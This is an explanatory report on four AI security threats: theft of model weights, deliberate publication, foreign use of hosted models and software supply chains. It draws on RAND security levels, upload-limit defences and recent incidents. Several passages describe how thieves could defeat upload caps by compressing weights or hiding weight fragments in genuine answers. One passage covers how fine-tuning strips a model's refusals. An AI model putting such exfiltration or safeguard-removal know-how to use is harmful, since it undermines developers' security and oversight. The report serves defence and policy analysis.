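# Weight theft, open release, foreign access to hosted models and software supply chains: four AI security threats and the laws that confuse them

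## What weights, hosted models and software dependencies are

AI model security deals with who can obtain an advanced AI model, who can use it, and who can tamper with the software around it. Lawmakers and commentators often confuse four different dangers in this field: thieves copying a model that its developer keeps private, developers publishing a model for anyone to download, people in rival countries using a model over the internet, and flaws or sabotage in the freely shared software on which most computer systems run. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a model physically consists of and which parts move when somebody uses it.

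### Weights

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer runs a huge number of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time, until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explains in a report on open models that the weights determine which output the model produces for a given input. Running a model also takes its architecture (the plan of the calculations that combine the weights with the input) and enough computing power. But anyone who has the weights can skip the expense of training.

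The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, so the best figures come from a Chinese developer. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 online. The specification sheet, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and test scores near those of the best private models of that summer. K3 scored 93.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but trailed by ten points on a broader exam. K3's November 2026 successor has the same number of weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

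The size of the file depends on the number of weights and the precision of each. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at four bits, and if all of them were stored that way, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. The difference is presumably due to the parts that Moonshot keeps at higher precision, and the whole download would fit on a single two-terabyte drive.

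Running the model is harder than storing it, because the weights must fit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. K3 divides most of its weights into 896 blocks, or "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. This reduces calculation, since the model uses only about 104 billion weights at a time, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the team behind a widely used program for running models, K3 barely fits in one Nvidia machine with eight B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200 chips.

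*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has about a seventh as many weights as K3, cost at least $200,000. Renting chips costs less at first, and some small models run on a personal computer. The paper therefore distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible. For someone who has the file but no GPUs, the model is available but not accessible. This difference matters little to a large company or a government, but it may prevent a lone hobbyist from running a frontier-sized model.

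### What a request to a hosted model brings back

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, so they never handle the weights. People type into a website or an app, and other companies' programs connect through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies.

Anthropic's *working with messages*, a page of instructions for programmers, shows a very simple request. The customer's program sends Anthropic's server a secret key that identifies the account, the name of the model, a limit of 1,024 tokens on the reply, and the text "Hello, Claude". The server checks the key, splits the text into tokens and runs them through the weights, which are already in its GPUs' memory. It then sends back the text "Hello!", along with an ID for the reply, the reason the model stopped, and a count of the tokens (12 in and 6 out). The whole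 reply is a few hundred characters long. It contains none of the weights, and a customer would not receive them even by sending requests all year.

The text may still be valuable. It may be working code or advice on a weapon, and a rival with enough of it can use it to train another model, which engineers call distillation. But every answer passes through the provider first, so the provider can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. It can also set different limits for different customers. For example, OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists a setting that selects one of three access programmes for cybersecurity work for each request.

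### Downloading a model and installing a package

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer publishes the code and data used in training. A closed-weight model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Once someone has downloaded K3's 1.56-terabyte file, their requests to the model need never leave their own machines.

NTIA names three consequences of publishing a model's weights. First, users can alter the model, for example by training it a little further on new data, which takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some users adapt a model to a neglected language, while others remove its safeguards. Second, the developer can no longer see how people use the model or withdraw it. The French company Mistral published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server, so nobody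 could have withdrawn it by taking it down from a single website. Third, because users run the model on hardware that they own or rent, they can keep hospital records or bank data to themselves, which protects privacy but also makes misuse harder to detect. NTIA adds that large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect than they do on a small model that fits on a laptop.

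A model can be both open-weight and hosted. Within a day of K3's publication, Willison counted seven companies offering it through one online marketplace, most of them at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. Their customers were using a hosted model whose weights were public. By contrast, customers can use a closed-weight model only on servers that its developer controls or has approved.

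Installing software differs from both. To run a Kimi model, a user needs a program such as vLLM, and vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5 Usage Guide* gives a short installation command for an earlier version of the model. The installer fetches vLLM, reads its list of required packages, fetches those, and repeats the process for each one until nothing is missing. Each of these packages is a dependency, meaning outside code that the program needs to work. The user has picked one package and received many, most of them by programmers the user has never heard of. When K3 came out, its dependencies were complicated enough that the vLLM team offered only ready-made bundles with everything inside, including some components that did not yet have a finished version.

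Weights do nothing until a program reads them, whereas a package is itself a set of instructions and runs with whatever permissions the user gives it. A fault in one obscure dependency can therefore reach every product built on it. Model files can also come with program code, and vLLM's launch command for K3 includes an option called "trust-remote-code" that allows such code to run on the user's computer. A product's software supply chain is all the outside code, packages, tools and model files it depends on.

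### Four threats and three questions

This report covers four dangers. Weight theft is copying a closed-weight model's weights without the developer's permission. Publication of weights means the developer deliberately makes them downloadable. Foreign use of a hosted model means people or governments abroad send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on the server. A software supply-chain failure is an accidental or planted flaw in shared code that harms those who depend on that code.

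The four threats differ in who acts, what the act changes, and which control works. A control here is any technical or legal measure meant to prevent an event or reduce its harm. A description of who acts should cover motive, skill and resources as well as a name, since a bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service may attempt the same break-in with very different chances of success. The choice of control depends heavily on who acts. For example, better server security does not stop a developer who wants to publish its model's weights, and checking customers' identities does not repair a faulty software package.

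The choice of control also depends on whether the owner consents to what happens and whether anybody can withdraw access afterwards.

| Event | Who acts | Does the owner consent? | Can the owner withdraw access later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | An intruder or a disloyal employee | No | No |
| Publication of weights | The developer | Yes | No |
| Foreign use of a hosted model | A customer abroad | Usually, unless the customer hides their identity or location | Yes, for future requests; the customer keeps past answers |
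| Flaws and sabotage in shared software | A careless or hostile contributor | To the sharing of the code, but not to sabotage | In part: the maintainers can issue a repair, but users have to install it |

Theft and publication have the same answer in the last column because both put a copy of the weights outside the developer's control, and nobody can recall it. This may be one reason people confuse them. They call for different measures, because a government can expect a developer to obey an order not to publish, but no such order stops a thief. Publication also gives the weights to everyone on the same day, whereas a thief may well keep them secret, since a stolen model is worth more to someone whose rivals lack it.

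### Counterfactual impact

What changes because of an act is a question about a comparison. The counterfactual impact of an event is the difference between two expected harms, where an expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up:

*counterfactual impact = expected harm if the event happens − expected harm if it does not*

The second quantity is rarely zero, because people who cannot get one tool will use another.

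In an invented example, a criminal gang plans a fraud that would cost its victims $100 million. With the stolen weights of a certain model, the gang has a 6% chance of success, so the expected harm is $6 million. Without them, it would use an open-weight model already on the internet and have a 4% chance, for an expected harm of $4 million. The counterfactual impact of the theft is the difference, $2 million. If no comparable open-weight model existed and the gang's chance without the stolen one were only 1%, the same theft would have an impact of $5 million. If the thief were instead an intelligence agency that already had an equally good model, the impact on this particular harm would be zero. Impact can even be negative, as when publishing a model helps banks to spot fraud more than it helps gangs to commit it.

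Writers on open models call the same idea marginal risk. NTIA's test for it is fairly strict. A risk of published weights counts as marginal only if it exceeds both the risk from closed models and the risk from other technology such as search engines, and adds to the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA also warns that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, so their results give a baseline for judging the next model but don't measure what it will add. Real estimates of counterfactual impact are therefore much less certain than the percentages in the example. They also depend on which other routes to the same capability remain available.

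### Export control, and three words with several meanings

Many proposals for all four threats borrow from export control, the body of law on sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad. In the United States, the main rules for civilian technology are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Under BIS's *Part 732*, an exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The item's entry on a control list gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows whether those reasons require a licence for the destination country. A forbidden recipient or purpose can block a shipment even when the item is not on the list. An exporter who needs a licence must apply to BIS unless an exception covers the case.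 The rules deliberately exclude most unclassified software that the public can get and pass on freely, under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, though some encryption and firearms software is still covered. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* relies on this provision in arguing that most open-source projects need no licence.

"Release" is especially easy to misread because it has several meanings. Developers can use it to mean publishing a model's weights or opening a hosted model to customers. Moonshot did both with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but on different dates. TechNode reports that the model was available through the company's apps and API before the weights came out on 5 November. In export law, under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when somebody passes such material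 to them in speech or writing. If an engineer in California describes controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, that conversation can be a release, and the law may treat it as a "deemed export".

"Open source" has a settled meaning for ordinary software, which is that the source code is public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. The term is used loosely for AI models. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, applies it to K3 and describes the model's licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Willison found that Moonshot had dropped that description and consistently wrote "open weight". The K3 licence also requires a business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement before commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Ordinary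 software with that kind of restriction would not qualify as open source.

"Supply chain" can mean the software dependencies described above, but in discussions of AI it as often means the factories that make chips and the companies that ship them. When government buyers call a company a supply-chain risk, they mean that a hostile party could use the company's products to spy on the government or sabotage it. They can make that judgement from the company's ownership alone, even if no one has found a fault in its code.

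## Theft of weights that a developer keeps private

Copying private weights without the owner's consent is theft, even if nobody breaks into anything. An engineer at an AI company may have permission to load the weights onto the company's servers every day, but not to copy them to a personal drive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), takes the same view of secret training methods. It treats an insider who passes secrets to outsiders as acting without authorisation, even if the insider's own password gives access to every file.

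A leak by a licensed partner is harder to classify, because the partner obtained its own copy honestly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on an internet forum for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model under the name "Miqu". Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both leaks fit the definition, because the people who downloaded the files received copies that neither company had agreed to give them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites news reports of the two leaks when it states that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

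The leaks had much the same effect as publication, since anyone could download the files. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. But a partner's leak calls for different precautions from a break-in. Better server security at Meta would not have helped, because Meta itself sent the weights to outsiders. It could have chosen fewer recipients, let them use the model on Meta's own machines, or hidden a different mark in each copy to identify the source of any leak.

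Stealing the recipe for training a model, but not its weights, falls outside the definition. The thief has no model to run until they train one, which takes chips, data and engineers. Training a rival model on a hosted model's answers is also excluded because it produces a different set of weights, although RAND counts it as a way of stealing a model.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public account of who might steal weights and what it would take to stop them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attacks into five levels by the people, time and money behind each operation, and defined five security levels to match. Security level 3, for example, would probably stop a level 3 attack.

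| Level | Typical attackers | Effort behind one operation | Some measures that the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | Storage of weights on servers only, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
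| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Software interfaces that make copying hard, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 specialists for a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of outbound data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
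| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists for years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as a next step. It keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the chip. RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use as of mid-2024.

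RAND then listed 38 ways of getting at weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks, which include compromised software packages
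- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each level of attacker. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take further attacks. The scores refer to a single operation, so they understate the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each operation had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations would succeed is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. RAND believes that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year.

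The scores determine the security level of each defence, which is the lowest level at which the matching attackers could plausibly use the vector it protects against. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for attackers of levels 1 to 3 but feasible for states, so a company can ignore those eight if it is worried only about criminals and not about foreign intelligence services. Strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. For example, even excellent encryption will not keep the weights safe if there is a forgotten second copy on a poorly guarded server.

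RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. This is because customers need to reach a commercial model over the internet, and RAND did not believe that standard products could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND also defined level 5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

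All of this rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about amateurs than about states. On levels 4 and 5, some thought that the level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. Some wanted to reduce the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or impractical. RAND gives several reasons why its scores may be too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the most advanced state operations they knew of had never become public, so a list of known attacks leaves out most of the dangerous ones.

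### Training methods are harder to guard

The 2026 RAND report applies the same scheme to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Most come from the earlier report, but six are new, such as looking over someone's shoulder, bugging a room, drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The new vectors have little to do with computers because people can pass on an insight by talking, which they can't do with weights. Participants in RAND's workshop noted that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design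 behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Weights are also easier to keep in one place than training methods. From security level 2 upwards, a company stores weights only on servers, not on laptops, which removes many opportunities for theft. It cannot do the same with a training method, which exists in code, documents, slides, chat messages and the memories of the researchers who use it. To protect methods, the report mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. At level 2, this means informally limiting information to the teams that need it. At level 5, no one may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Companies need these measures as well as protection for the weights, partly because the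 weights can reveal some of the methods.

Stolen weights and stolen methods are useful to different people. Anyone with enough chips can run stolen weights immediately. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains from then on, but only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to train models. A method may well be more useful than weights to a large rival laboratory, but a criminal gang would have little use for one, except perhaps to sell it.

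### Limiting outbound data

The size of the weights suggests a defence that would be useless for most other secrets. The time needed to copy a file over a network is a simple division:

*time = size of the file ÷ rate of outbound data*

A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in about 2.2 hours. If the data centre physically could not send out more than 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 1,000 days, and copying Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would take 1,560 days. This limit would not prevent the theft of a written description of a training method, which might fill only a few kilobytes.

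Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues for such a cap. The cap is attractive because it could work even against an intruder who controls every computer that holds the model. Counting the bits that leave through a cable is simple, so the developer could assign the job to several independent devices that run very little software an intruder could attack.

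The 1,000-day figure assumes that the thief can only send the weights out over the cable, that the cap holds, and that the file cannot be made smaller. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. An employee could carry the weights out on a portable drive. A trillion weights stored at four bits each, as most of K3's are, would take 500 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves can shorten the job by compressing the weights much more heavily than a developer would.

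Answers to paying customers are a bigger problem, because they have to leave by the same route. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 follow-up to Greenblatt's post, estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte. A cap high enough to let that text through would delay a thief by about one day. A developer can divide the traffic among several data centres, each with its own lower cap. With ten centres capped at 100 gigabytes a day each, a thief with access to one would need ten days, but a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in one day.

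The developer can make the cap tighter by sending less. Customers already have their questions, so only the answers need to leave. Greenblatt also proposes compressing the answers with a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. One copy of the weak model runs next to the strong one, and another runs outside the protected area. Both copies make the same prediction for each next token of the answer, so the protected side only has to send enough information to correct that prediction. A token to which the weak model gives probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to send, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of 93% takes about a tenth of a bit.

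Redwood Research suggests that, in an optimistic case, this might shrink the answers a hundredfold. If it did so for 1 terabyte of text a day, the cap could fall to 10 gigabytes a day and the theft would take 100 days. In practice it would probably take longer, because the thief would have to share the cable with real customers. The thief could hide pieces of the weights inside genuine answers, but customers may notice if the answers get worse. The developer can also keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's behaviour, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together.

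Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that compression and caps would at least be a useful defence. The developers' own traffic figures would settle much of the question, but they are mostly secret. Some of RAND's experts called limits on output extremely useful and cheap, while others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Rinberg, an AI security researcher, reports that Anthropic has adopted upload limits to protect its weights.

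Even if a cap worked perfectly, an intruder may still be able to use the model where it is, without the usual monitoring. Greenblatt considers this a serious problem, but much less bad than losing the weights, because the developer can end it after discovering the intrusion.

### What a thief gains and lacks

To run stolen weights, a thief still needs the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is hard to keep secret, according to RAND, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a frontier model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a billion tokens would have cost under $5,000. The thief avoids the far higher cost of training, which was a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

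The thief also escapes the provider's supervision and can train away the model's refusals, as users of a published model can. The owner may not know about the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

But the stolen model will not improve, because the thief gets none of the developer's later fixes or successor models. Serving a large number of users would also take many of the expensive machines that a frontier model needs. The copy loses value as competitors catch up, and once an equally good open-weight model is available, the theft makes almost no difference to most kinds of misuse. Delaying the thief is therefore a real defence, since someone who needed 1,000 days to copy a model would end up with one that was nearly three years old.

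For criminals who want money, stealing access to a hosted model is easier than stealing its weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes this practice, known as "LLMjacking". Hackers steal the credentials that a company uses to reach a model, resell the access and leave the company to pay. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and a total of $1 million at some victims. This is not weight theft, since the weights stay on the provider's servers and the provider can cancel the stolen credentials. But it suggests that most profit-seeking criminals have little reason to try to steal weights. States and rival developers have more reason to try, because they have the chips to run a stolen model and may care more about secrecy than cost.

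### Known cases

As of early December 2026, no leading AI developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of one of its private models. The closest known case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a California company that runs and customises models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, criminals used stolen credentials to get into its systems. Later that month they returned through an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks's development machines.

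Accounts differ on what the intruders obtained. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, they had access to a few customers' unfinished model weights, credentials and parts of datasets. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, reports that the breach affected model weights, whereas Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". If the intruders copied the weights, this was weight theft by the definition above, though the models belonged to customers rather than a leading laboratory, and the group seems to have been after access tokens to resell. The second intrusion is still relevant because it began at a supplier, and RAND's third security level already requires suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself.

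Two other incidents that October involved leading developers. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A microphone could record ideas discussed in the room, but it would be a poor way to steal terabytes of data. In the other incident, the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in less than 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. It shows that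 outsiders can get into parts of a leading developer's network, but it gives little evidence about the defences around the weights, which a careful company keeps on separate systems.

The best-known prosecution in this field did not concern weights either. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said that Ding had uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while becoming involved with Chinese technology companies, and had founded one of them. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that the files covered Google's AI chips, networking equipment and the software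 that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. A company could use these files to try to build the machines for training models, but they did not include a finished model.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. The trial produced no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone who did, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The seven convictions for trade-secret theft stood, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. No one has reported that Ding took a model, and the court did not find that he acted for China, so commentators are wrong to cite the case as proof that China steals American models.

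The absence of a confirmed theft is decent evidence that no one has stolen a leading private model and posted it online, since people would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen one, because states have good reason to keep a stolen model to themselves. RAND notes that most advanced hacking groups remain undiscovered for years.

### Developers' security targets

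In 2025 some developers published security targets that resemble RAND's levels. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 that May, it introduced protections called ASL-3, which it designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. They were not designed to stop states that single out the company, or insiders who work directly with the systems that hold the weights. This target is a little below RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's levels by name and recommends higher ones for more dangerous abilities, up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

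These are the companies' own targets, and they don't show that the defences would hold. Developers have promised the least protection against the attackers with the strongest motive to steal weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have lower-level measures in place, and that level 3 was probably achievable in a fairly normal company. Levels 4 and 5 would change how people work and might need government help.

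### The law on stolen weights

American trade-secret law is well suited to the theft of private weights. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This clearly covers private weights on a guarded server but not published weights. The law applies to both insiders and outside hackers, and the owner can sue for damages even if the government does not prosecute.

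As the Ding case shows, to prove economic espionage, the more serious charge, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, not just a foreign company or foreign colleagues. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls this requirement "the whole of the difference" between the two sets of charges. Economic espionage carries a maximum sentence of 15 years per count, compared with 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

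The main computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is better suited to hackers than to insiders. It punishes people who enter a computer system without permission or reach parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover people who misuse files they are entitled to open. An engineer who works with the weights every day and takes a copy home may therefore escape the Act, but would still face trade-secret charges.

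All these laws punish thieves, but none does much to deter a foreign intelligence officer whom no American court can reach. Two newer sets of rules put duties on the developer instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. It does not prescribe a security level, so a company could comply with a modest target as long as it described the target truthfully and kept to it. The word "unreleased" is ambiguous for a hosted model, which is on sale to the public while its weights remain private, but the sensible reading is that the duty covers those weights. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only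 if it leads to death or injury, which a quiet theft by a foreign state might never do.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Those that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must say which attackers their defences should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders other than states. That minimum is roughly RAND's level 3. The code also calls for a register of every device and location that holds the weights, strong encryption in storage and in transit, and controls against copying to devices that the company does not manage. Developers must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning that weights were stolen in a serious breach, even if no one has been hurt. The duty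 to protect the weights no longer applies to models that the developer has chosen to publish.

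## Deliberate publication of weights

Publishing weights has three defining features: the developer consents, anyone can download the file, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The second feature distinguishes it from sharing weights privately with a partner.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition. It counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer sets a minimum age for users or forbids certain uses.

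Many developers require people to fill in a form before downloading a model's weights. The developer has still published the model if anyone who enters a name and accepts the terms gets the file. If staff check each applicant and accept only researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA in 2023, the developer has only shared it. This difference may not last, though. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

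Offering weights for download is publication even if the licence permits only research. The licence limits the lawful uses of the file, but people can still use it in other ways. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models had served Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

In a staged release, only the last step is publication. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced its model GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners tested it first, and wider access through an API followed. Z.ai could still have decided to withhold the weights until it published them on 28 August. The licence requires a security review only from organisations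 with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports. That condition may restrain large cloud companies but will not restrain criminals.

### The developer and the misuser

Publishing a model and misusing it are separate acts, usually by different people. The developer is normally a known company and may have good reasons to publish. Whoever misuses the model does so later, may live in another country and never has to contact the developer.

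*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides a released model's users into four groups by ability. Ordinary users run the model as it is, perhaps with published tricks for getting around its refusals. Skilled developers can retrain it on a single machine. Professional teams can rework it thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to the original developer's. These groups can also help each other. For example, once a professional team trains away a model's refusals and posts the result, ordinary users can run it without special skills. An estimate of who could misuse a model should therefore include people who could not modify it themselves.

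The largest models are still too big for some people to run themselves. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle "brutal". But a user without that hardware can pay a company that hosts the altered model.

The developer and the misuser require different laws. A government can order a developer to test a model, delay it or keep it private, but that order doesn't affect a fraudster who already has a copy. The government can prosecute the fraudster under criminal law if the police can find them. Tse and colleagues leave open the unsettled question of how much responsibility the developer should bear for a stranger's use of an altered copy.

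### Judging the marginal risk of a cyberattack

Marginal risk, or counterfactual impact, is easy to define but hard to estimate. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it, based on threat modelling in computer security. They apply the steps to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Their answers date from February 2024.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the method and the likely attackers. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to look for flaws that they can exploit.
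2. **Estimate the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **List the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first and repair what they find. Companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and good networks have several layers of protection.
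4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The paper found no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. A closed model's provider can watch for misuse, but searching for flaws is also ordinary security work, so the provider may not be able to tell an attacker from a defender.
5. **Consider how easily defences can adapt.** Language models had already improved a widely used fuzzing service, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
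6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models will not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

The paper concluded that the marginal risk was low, but it reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models had already caused clear harm of this kind, and defence seemed hard because the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops. Open weights can therefore have very different effects on different kinds of misuse.

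Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. These gaps explained some of the disagreement between researchers, who had often answered different parts of the question, but did not prove the studies wrong. The six steps do not settle whether to publish, because they leave out the benefits of publication and any danger that nobody has thought of.

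### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of open models had mostly tested the version they planned to publish and reported how often it refused dangerous requests. Such tests reveal little about what an attacker could do after retraining the model. OpenAI tried to find out before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

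They imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained one version on biology questions and web browsing, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.

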